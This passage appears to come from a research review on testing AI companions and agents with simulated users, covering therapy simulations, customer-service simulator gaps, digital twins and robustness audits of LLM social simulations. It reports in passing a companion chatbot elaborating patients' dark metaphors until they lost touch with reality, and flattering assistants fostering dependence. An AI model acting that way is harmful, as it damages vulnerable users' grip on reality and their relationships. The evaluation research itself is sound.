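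| Gemini 2.5 Flash, motivational interviewing | 262 | Improved | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | No clear change | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5), motivational interviewing | 362 | No clear change | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | Worsened | 4 |

Therapy instructions seemed to make ChatGPT less safe overall, although it checked for risk more often with them. The differences in suicides could easily be due to chance.

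The booklet result is a reason for caution. Patients in these five conditions completed 339 sessions and had 1,598 adverse events, or almost five per simulated week. The model had instructions to select plausible adverse events from a list of ten, which may have made it more likely to report some. Steenstra and colleagues had no untreated group, so they cannot tell how many events the simulation would have produced without treatment. The totals also depend on how long patients stayed, so events per week would be a fairer comparison, although dropout rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

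Patients completed only 369 of the 720 planned sessions because so many dropped out or died. If the patients who were doing badly left first, the average recovery score of the rest could rise even if nobody improved. The researchers tracked each patient over time with statistical models, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also point out that people with milder drinking problems often stop after one or two sessions, so not every dropout is a failure.

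Nine clinicians and students rated the realism of 30 of these cases. The average was 3.77 out of 5, and the simulated weeks between sessions were rated higher, at 4.27. But all 30 cases came from first sessions, so the ratings do not show whether patients were still realistic by week four. Steenstra and colleagues warn that persona drift in longer simulations could make a hostile patient agreeable, which would look like therapeutic success. Drift alone can't explain the results so far, since patients improved in only two of the five conditions.

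In the most disturbing conversations, Character.AI's chatbot elaborated on patients' dark metaphors until some patients seemed to lose touch with reality. This behaviour did not need weeks to develop and might have appeared in a single long conversation, but measuring recovery and dropout required repeated sessions.

### Real products and other people

Both simulations mostly tested models with added instructions, although the therapy study included one consumer product. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the companion app Replika itself. The study used nine personas with conditions such as depression and eating disorders, and collected 1,674 pairs of messages and replies across 25 high-risk scenarios. Long simulations could test an app's own memory in the same way, instead of a memory that researchers supply.

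Researchers could also score warmth separately from the quality of the help. *CompanionBench* (2026) does this because a warm reply may still be flattery, while a good companion sometimes has to disagree. TSJ's single score sometimes combines the two. The top score for a talking toy, for example, requires both a correct explanation and emotional reassurance. With separate scores, researchers could see whether a companion stays as warm over the month but challenges the user less and less.

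The simulations also don't model the user's friends and relatives as independent agents. *Longer term behaviour of generative companion AIs*, the early proposal for testing companions in a simulated town, would have given the user neighbours with lives of their own. In TSJ and the therapy simulation, other people appear only in the scenes and journals that a model writes. If the lonely girl ignores a friend for two weeks, the friend cannot feel hurt, give up on her or turn up at her door, because no agent plays the friend.

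## Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Simulated people behave only roughly like real ones. In direct comparisons, they come fairly close to human averages, but they are politer, more cooperative and more alike than real people. They are also poor at predicting what a particular person will do. Similarly, in the trust games described earlier, the models sent about as much money as people did but reacted less to how their partners treated them.

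The most detailed comparisons come from customer service, where researchers can give real and simulated people the same task and the same AI agent.

### Real and simulated customers

In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent helps an airline or shop customer with tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. A language model normally plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults play the same customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

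The researchers combined their measures into the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + C + E) / 6

- D1 compares communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- D2 compares how much information customers give at a time.
- D3 compares how they seek clarification and express uncertainty.
- D4 compares their reactions to problems, such as blaming the agent or trying another approach.
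- C compares how often the agent succeeds with real and simulated customers on tasks of similar difficulty.
- E compares the ratings that they give the agent afterwards.

The first four scores come from comparing rates:

score = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

For example, 15.3 per cent of people's messages and 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's were polite, which gives a score of 48. Short messages made up 29.0 per cent of people's messages and 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 7.

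When the researchers compared different groups of people with one another, the groups scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated customers complained less than real ones and tended to give all the details at once, where a real customer might just ask for help with a return. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look more capable than it was. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones.

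Simulated customers also gave more favourable feedback. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher than people's by 55 per cent of the rating scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18 per cent of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A simulated woman with the same bias might report that she enjoyed talking to almost any assistant.

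More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's position on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, did not reliably predict its index. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the newer GPT-5 scored 72.4. Better instructions are not a simple fix either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a profile that took account of their findings. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

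The true gap may be larger than these figures, because the human participants were also playing a role. Someone with an invented flight booking has less reason to lose their temper than a stranded passenger. The index also compares overall rates rather than individuals. If 15 per cent of messages are polite, everyone may be polite now and then, or a few people may be polite all the time. A simulator could therefore get a perfect score for politeness with customers who all behave the same way, even if real customers differ.

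### Errors that differ between groups

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited about 40 people for most groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers ran each of the 18 tasks five times with a simulated customer and used the results to sort the tasks into six levels of difficulty. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks and always succeeded on the easiest, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design. The error in the table is the average gap between real and simulated success rates across the six levels, regardless of direction.

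| Customers aged 18–34 | Error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |

Simulated customers matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English least well. With about 40 people per group, small differences in error could be due to chance, and success rates did not differ significantly between countries. There is stronger evidence of a gap between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. The Standard American English speakers were white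 and the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the gap may partly reflect differences other than dialect.

An overall average would hide much of this error. The agent's success rate with all US participants was 45.2 per cent, only about 5 points below the simulated rate, but the error across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with real people and less often with simulated customers. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with real people and 60 per cent with simulated customers.

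Some of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and would count as impossible. The agent would probably succeed more often in a second set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. But this effect cannot explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same five runs.

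The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with real customers to the customer alone, compared with 40.0 per cent with simulated customers. Real people misunderstand instructions or follow only part of them. In the sisters' case, advice could do harm because the woman remembered only half of it, and a simulation in which she followed advice precisely would never show that harm.

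### Assistants that train with simulated people

Developers also use simulated people to train assistants, which provides another test of realism. If the simulated people are realistic, an assistant that learns to do well with them should also do well with real people.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different user simulators. The simplest simulator was a general-purpose model told to role-play a user. For another, they fine-tuned the same model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Language-model judges scored each conversation, and each copy of the assistant learned from its scores.

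Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two of the assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores out of 100 for simulated conversations.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
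| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The judges may partly explain this gap, because the same models scored the assistants in training and in these tests. But both trained assistants had the same judges, so the judges alone cannot explain why only one of them did better with people.

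Using a larger model to simulate users produced a significantly better assistant only when that model was fine-tuned rather than role-playing. Suh and colleagues also made the role-playing more realistic by using real opening messages and giving the simulated users varied personalities. On a benchmark of real conversations, this raised the assistant's win rate against the original from 55.4 to 61.3 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent for training with the fine-tuned simulator. They did not test these improved versions with people.

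Fine-tuning on human messages does not always help, however. UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned in much the same way, scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service comparison. This may be because a customer with a complicated return has to follow detailed instructions, while someone chatting about a blog post can improvise. A simulator that works well in one setting may work badly in another, and neither study tested family quarrels. The participants also chose the replies they preferred, and people may prefer a flattering reply that does them harm.

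### The average persona

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models tend to act as an "average persona", giving typical responses and leaving out unusual ones. For example, in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

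Wu and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for predicting common expressions. That explanation seems incomplete, because a model that had learned the true frequencies would give rare answers at their true rate. Whatever the cause, this can seriously affect a study of relationships.

In an invented example, ten real women and ten simulated women rate their trust in their sisters from 0 to 10, and a woman breaks off contact if her trust is 2 or lower. A month with a flattering assistant lowers everyone's trust by 1.

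| | Real women | Simulated women |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before | 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Women who have broken off contact | 1 | 0 |
| Trust after | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Women who have broken off contact | 3 | 0 |

The simulation predicts the average effect exactly but misses every broken relationship, and it could miss dependence in the same way. Suppose the starting scores measured trust in the assistant instead, flattery raised them by 1, and a woman with a score of 8 or more relied on the assistant for every decision. The number of dependent women would rise from one to three among the real women and stay at zero among the simulated ones.

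A lack of variety among simulated people is a bigger problem for studying vulnerability than for estimating averages, because serious harm may happen only to the few people at the extremes, and an average persona leaves them out.

Differences between people also affect whether a quarrel spreads. In a threshold model like the one the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978, each person joins in once enough others have. Suppose one of ten relatives would stop speaking to the sister unprompted, another would stop after one relative had, another after two, and so on up to nine. The first stops, then the second, and eventually all ten have stopped. If every relative instead had a threshold of 4 or 5, the average would be about the same, but they would all keep speaking to her.

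Testers can add the missing extremes by writing personas of vulnerable people. These personas can show how a chatbot treats a person in crisis, but the testers decide how many to include, so the results cannot show how common the harm would be. Varied profiles also do not guarantee varied behaviour. Wu and colleagues cite evacuation simulations in which agents took surprisingly similar paths despite their different personas. Clinicians' ratings of realism, like those in the mental health studies, cannot rule out this problem, because every message can look realistic even if the group lacks variety.

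Researchers often do not check whether simulated people behave like real ones. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, of which 14 compared their results with human data or findings from earlier research. All 14 checked averages, but only nine checked how much individuals varied, and most of those nine found less variation among simulated people than among real ones.

### Do agents act according to their stated traits?

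In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested one kind of behavioural coherence, whether agents act in line with their own stated attitudes. For example, a simulated woman who describes herself as stubborn should be hard to persuade. They asked agents for their views on topics such as taxes and Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and how open they were to changing their minds. The agents then talked in pairs, and a judge scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

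Nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters played the agents. Many reproduced the obvious patterns. In five models, agents agreed less when their views were further apart, and in seven, more open agents agreed more. But at most one model passed each of the four more detailed tests.

With Gemma 3 12B, pairs of agents who both strongly liked something scored 4.8 for agreement, while pairs who both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6, even though they also shared a view. Among pairs with opposite views, the least open agents agreed the most, and telling agents to take a firm stance slightly raised agreement instead of lowering it.

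These faults could distort the simulation of the sisters. A woman whose profile describes her as stubborn might give in quickly. If an assistant encouraged both sisters to resent their brother, their shared dislike might not bring them closer, even though it could in a real family.

Mooney and colleagues compared the agents with predictions from psychological theories rather than with real conversations, and some people might fail the same tests. The judge may also have mistaken hostility towards a topic for disagreement between the speakers, and larger models may be more coherent. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that models' statements about trust often did not match their behaviour.

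### Copies of real people

Researchers have tried to avoid stereotyped personas by copying particular individuals. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a digital twin draws on one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts to create an agent for each person. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a major US survey, 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

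The 85 per cent figure is the agents' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If a woman gave the same answer to 80 of 100 questions the second time, and her agent matched 68 of her original answers, the agent would score 68/80, or 85 per cent, even though only 68 per cent of its answers were right.

A later test was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a digital twin of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers.

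| Information about the person | Accuracy (from 0 to 1) | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answers are to the person's. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. A model can do well on this measure by predicting a typical answer for everyone. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. At 0.197, the twins' answers explain only about 4 per cent of the differences between people, so a twin would be a poor guide to which women will stop calling their sisters.

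The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the twins in the later test were based on survey answers instead of interviews and the teams calculated their correlations differently. Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people for each outcome, which is a better test of whether a twin captures an individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise argues that richer personas do not reproduce individuals faithfully.

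The kind of information a model gets about a person may matter more than the amount. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested how well three small models could predict real users' comments in English, German and Luxembourgish. Giving the models examples of a user's past comments worked better than giving them a written biography. This suggests that researchers who want to simulate a person should use that person's past messages, with their consent, instead of a description.

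In English, fine-tuning on real comments brought the predictions closer to the real comments in both style and meaning. In Luxembourgish, it brought them closer in length and wording but further away in meaning. Fine-tuning can therefore make a simulated person sound more like the real one but represent their views less well.

### The case for simulated people

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defends the approach for what researchers could develop, and does not claim that today's simulations can already replace people. The method is young, and its critics' results do not rule out more modest uses.

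Some group results hold up fairly well. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' mean answers differed from people's by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers would expect about as much error from a survey of ten people. That may be enough for a rough first look, and *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulations to help design experiments before people take part. A survey becomes more precise as more people answer it, but adding more twins does not remove an error they share.

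Models trained on human responses may do better. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a simulation got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3 per cent of 400 comparisons from opinion surveys. Its training data included other material from the same families of surveys, which probably made the task easier. The same paper describes SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on people's responses to experiments. In new studies, it matched the spread of answers 26 per cent better than the model it started from.

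Simulated people may also be good enough to rank AI systems even when they cannot predict individuals. If simulated customers add 10 points to every agent's success rate, the best agent still comes first. Suh and colleagues' results only partly support this. The fine-tuned simulator gave its highest score to the assistant that people liked best. But the role-playing simulator rated the two trained assistants almost equally, and both simulators rated the second trained assistant much higher than the original, though people liked it no better.

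Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That check matters most when the systems differ in how they handle behaviour that simulated people rarely show. For example, a frank assistant might make some real users so angry that they switch to one that flatters them. If simulated users thank the frank assistant and take its advice, the simulation will show the benefits of frankness but not the users it drives away, and may rank the two assistants in the wrong order.

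## Do the results survive changes to the setup?

A simulation is realistic if it resembles the world, and robust if its conclusions stay the same when researchers change details that should not matter. Suppose simulated sisters call each other as often as real sisters do, but flattery from an AI reduces the calls when the agents' profiles are written as paragraphs but not as bullet points. That simulation is realistic but not robust. A robust simulation can also be wrong, for example if it gives the same answer in every format because one simulated sister always forgives too easily.

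Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers have checked simulations for realism but neglected robustness. They want researchers to claim no more than a robustness audit supports, meaning a test of whether the result survives changes to the setup. They draw on a 2026 review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, in which Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argue that language models may make agents more lifelike, but also add new sources of uncertainty, such as cultural biases and sensitivity to prompts.

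### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

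GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives very similar figures for these comparisons and adds the table layout:

| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
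|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

The numbers are changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points.

The paragraph and the list differ in wording as well as layout. The paragraph describes a participant who adjusts its strategy "while staying competitive", whereas the list ends with a separate command to "stay strategic and competitive". The list and the table have almost the same wording, so comparing them is a better test of layout. GPT-5.2 cooperated 23 per cent of the time with the list and 97 per cent with the table, so layout alone affects its behaviour. Gemini behaved almost identically with the list and the table, so the change in wording from the paragraph may explain its drop.

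A model's sensitivity also depends on its partner. The researchers had each model play against four simple programs, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the model's last move. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also showed a larger change against copies of themselves than against the programs, but DeepSeek's change fell from 10 points to 1.

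GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern with the table. Switching from the paragraph to the table changed its cooperation rate by an average of 59 percentage points against the programs, but by only 1 percentage point against a copy of itself. Against the program that always cooperated, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. That is the largest gap possible, so it must have defected in every round with the table and in none with the paragraph. Yet two copies with the table almost always cooperated with each other. Testing a simulated woman on her own would therefore be a poor guide to how much her profile's layout affects her dealings with her sister.

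### Changes to wording, memory and networks

Ye and colleagues also described the same game in standard terms, in moral terms that contrasted cooperating fairly with exploiting the other player, and in terms that emphasised risk. In the follow-up, the moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points and DeepSeek's by 2, but did not clearly change Claude's or Gemini's.

Since cooperation cannot exceed 100 per cent, GPT-5.2 must have cooperated at most 81 per cent of the time with the standard wording. Yet the same persona paragraph produced 98 per cent cooperation in the layout test, which suggests that the prompts in the two tests differed in some other detail. The risk wording is also misleading because it describes cooperation as the safer choice, when a cooperator can end up with nothing and a defector always gets at least 1 point.

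The format of the game's history had much less effect. The researchers presented past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. These variations changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

Their other case study was a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing, and they saw only their direct neighbours' posts. The researchers measured how strongly the agents formed an echo chamber, in which they interacted mainly with others who shared their views. The results below are for GPT-5.2 in the original paper.

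| Change | Share of interactions between like-minded agents |
|---|---|
| Slightly more initial links between like-minded agents | Rose from 46% to 54% |
| Best-connected positions given to supporters of regulation instead of opponents | Rose from 69% to 76% |
| Ten posts in each agent's feed instead of five | Rose from 54% to 57% |
| More active agents, or a longer memory | No significant change |

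The first two changes alter the society itself, so a different result shows which societies the claim applies to, not that the simulation is unreliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that an echo chamber appears only if the network starts with enough links between like-minded agents, because they require the share of such links to pass 50 per cent. The least clustered network reaches only 46 per cent. However, their other measure, which adjusts for chance, implies that random mixing would give that network a share of only about 37 per cent, so by that standard it is already a mild echo chamber. The conclusion depends on the measure as well as the network.

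The follow-up reversed some of these findings for GPT-5.2. More active agents now strengthened the echo chamber, while a longer feed made no clear difference. The two papers use different statistical tests, but this cannot fully explain the change, because the estimated effect of the longer feed on the chance-adjusted measure fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

The follow-up also compared bullet-point and prose profiles in the social network. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, but the same target in only 55 per cent. Some of that disagreement could be chance, since two runs with the same layout would also differ. But the prose profiles produced a clearly weaker echo chamber across the 30 pairs of runs. If a change of layout led a simulated woman to call a friend instead of her sister, an audit that counted only her calls would miss it.

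### Agents that know what to expect

An experiment can also produce a social result because its prompts reveal what the researchers expect. People in psychology studies may likewise change their behaviour if they guess a study's purpose. The risk is greater with language models because their training data probably includes the classic experiments.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, examines 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the researcher, unawareness of the experiment's purpose, and realism, which here means comparison with human data. According to the review, 91.1 per cent of the studies failed to meet at least one requirement.

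To test whether models were unaware of a study's purpose, the researchers gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the simulation was about. The models identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 77 per cent for games about cooperation and trust and 91 per cent for games about shared resources, but only 25 per cent for open-ended societies. It was 72 per cent for a small group of studies on emotion, relationships and social support.

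These figures show how often models could work out the purpose when asked to guess. An agent in the middle of a simulation may never consider the question, so the figures don't show how often agents actually work it out. The six models were also newer than those in many of the original studies. An earlier test with older models had a recognition rate of 50.8 per cent, but it covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect the different sample.

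The same six models flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. This figure is less certain, because the share each model flagged ranged from 27 to 72 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, their agreement with human judgement was only moderate on average (kappa of 0.49). The models also tended to flag personality descriptions as steering, which human experts considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

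Reruns of five published experiments provide more direct evidence:

| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Balance among friends and enemies | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
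| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Following the majority | Agents discussed the question instead of reading a tally of answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a social network | Agents met through conversation and could not see how many friends others had | A few agents still became much more popular than the rest |

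*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that such effects often vanish or reverse, but most of the effects in its reruns weakened and one survived. The researchers chose to rerun experiments that broke the rules on control or unawareness, so the results cannot show how many of the 576 studies would fail.

The fake-news experiment is the clearest case of a result that depended partly on the prompt. The prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias and that the agents should do the same, and they repeated this instruction in their reasoning. When it was removed, agents asked for independent verification more often, although about a third still believed the news. The original experiment had therefore partly measured whether agents followed the instruction.

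The experiment on friends and enemies is harder to interpret. It tested the theory that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. The rerun hid the purpose from the agents, but it also gave them less information about who was friends with whom, so they may have been unable to apply the theory. The original result was also weak evidence for the theory, because if coin tosses decided whether each pair in a group of three were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible combinations (62.5 per cent) would count as balanced.

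*The PIMMUR Principles* allows researchers to make agents selfish if they want to know how selfish people behave. By the same reasoning, a persona for a vulnerable user may say that she is lonely. But if her prompt also says that lonely people come to depend on assistants that flatter them, researchers can't count her later dependence as a finding.

### Fluent talk and human-like mechanisms

Even a robust simulation with neutral prompts may produce human-sounding conversation by a process unlike human thought. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* against the fluency fallacy, the mistake of treating fluent, believable text as evidence of a human-like mechanism. They cite a test in which participants chatted with a person and a language model, then guessed which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the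 time, but this shows only that it can talk like a person.

The mechanism matters because two processes can produce the same conversation but respond differently to a change. Suppose a real woman and her simulated counterpart both say they are angry about an unpaid loan. The real woman is angry because her sister humiliated her when she asked for the money back. The model may be following a familiar story in which repayment leads to forgiveness. If the sister repays the loan, only the simulated woman forgives her. This difference would mislead researchers who use testbeds to learn what happens when something changes.

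Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that a society is more than agents sending messages, because institutions, money and access to information also shape what people do. A simulation's schedule also affects how its agents behave. If the software starts a chat with the assistant every evening but lets the sisters talk only on Sundays, the woman may grow closer to the assistant whatever it says.

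Making the agents more detailed does not necessarily help. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that language-model agents are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation. In Schelling's segregation model, researchers can trace the pattern to a single rule about neighbours, but in a simulated family, any of thousands of messages may have contributed to a broken relationship.

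Taillandier and colleagues therefore accept language-model agents for games and training exercises, and for generating hypotheses if the results hold with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different model. For explaining social behaviour, they recommend placing the models inside simulations with explicit rules. They warn, however, that a rigorous environment can make unproven behaviour look more credible than it is. For example, a simulation could track the sisters' bank balances exactly and still misrepresent how they argue.

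Simulated people often don't need to be as realistic in a test of AI conduct as in a model of society. To count how often an assistant takes the woman's side, researchers need her messages to be plausible, but they don't need to simulate a human-like mind. *The PIMMUR Principles* likewise exempts studies of how groups of machines behave, because these studies make no claims about people.

The reply does not help with claims about real families, where the objection about mechanism applies in full. Results about AI agents also still have to survive changes to the setup. GPT-5.2's cooperation with its own copy changed by about 75 points depending on the layout of the prompt, so a single figure for its natural level of cooperation would be wrong even as a claim about the model.

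### An audit of the sisters' experiment

Ye and colleagues provide a checklist for such audits called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It covers design choices at three levels:

- the agent, including its model, profile and memory;
- the interaction, including who talks to whom, when and how;
- the system, including the social network, its rules and its population.

A separate part covers how the same information is presented, including its layout, wording and order. TRAILS does not cover the choice of measure, so researchers have to check that too.

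The audit starts with a precise claim, such as the earlier invented result that flattery lowered the simulated woman's willingness to apologise from 0.55 to 0.45. Before looking at any new results, the researchers decide that the claim survives a change to the setup if flattery still lowers her willingness by at least 0.05.

The difference between the two assistants has to survive changes to the setup. If bullet-point profiles lower willingness to 0.35 with the neutral assistant and 0.25 with the flattering one, both levels have changed but the effect has not. If both assistants produce 0.35, the effect has disappeared. Ye and colleagues measured changes in levels and did not compare interventions, so their experiments don't show how often such a difference would survive.

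The researchers could try the following changes:

| Part of the setup | Change to try | If the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Give the profiles as a paragraph, a list and a table with the same wording | Withdraw the claim |
| Presentation | Reword the instructions, change their order and rename the sisters | Withdraw the claim |
| Presentation | Show the same memories as a transcript or a list | Withdraw the claim |
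| Agent | Remove any hint that flattery causes dependence or conflict | Withdraw the claim |
| Agent | Use models from several developers to play the sisters | Limit the claim to the models that show the effect |
| Interaction | Hide the purpose by mixing the quarrel with everyday requests | Withdraw the claim if agents merely acted on the purpose; limit it if less talk about the quarrel explains the change |
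| Interaction | Let the woman use the assistant weekly instead of daily | Limit the claim to daily use |
| System | Add a friend or a cousin who can step in | Limit the claim to isolated pairs |
| Measure | Count apologies as well as asking about willingness | Limit the claim to stated willingness |

The audit needs more runs than the original experiment. With 63 runs per assistant and the variation assumed earlier, an estimated reduction of 0.10 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.17, so the true reduction could be below the 0.05 limit. With 251 runs per assistant, the interval narrows to about 0.065 to 0.135. The claim then holds because the whole interval is above the limit.

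Suppose the researchers use 251 runs per assistant for every change, and the reduction is 0.09 with the list and 0.10 with the table. The claim survives both changes. If the reduction falls to 0.01 when they remove a sentence about lonely people becoming dependent, the interval runs from a reduction of 0.045 to an increase of 0.025. Every value in that interval falls short of the 0.05 limit, so they should withdraw the claim. A reduction of 0.03 would be inconclusive because its interval includes values on both sides of the limit.

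Ye and colleagues sort claims into four similar categories: robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive. They accept that no team can test everything, and ask for the strongest audits when a simulation is meant to guide policy. For the sisters, it makes sense to test the suggestive sentence and the layout of the profiles first, because failing either test would end the audit early. If the claim passes both, the researchers should also combine some changes, since a claim that holds under a new layout and a new model separately may still fail when both change at once.

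## Can studies of real people check the simulated effects?

A decisive test would first use a simulation to predict how a change in an AI's behaviour alters a relationship. For example, it might predict that a month of flattery from an AI lowers a woman's willingness to apologise to her sister by 10 points out of 100. Researchers would then give real people the same assistants and see whether the effect had the same direction and about the same size. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, although one may exist elsewhere.

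Suh and colleagues did part of this for writing assistants, but the nearest case to a relationship effect concerns how human a chatbot seems.

### Predicting how human a chatbot seems

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, which measures how often a chatbot shows 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or expressing empathy. Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the users in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a test with one question would have missed those instances.

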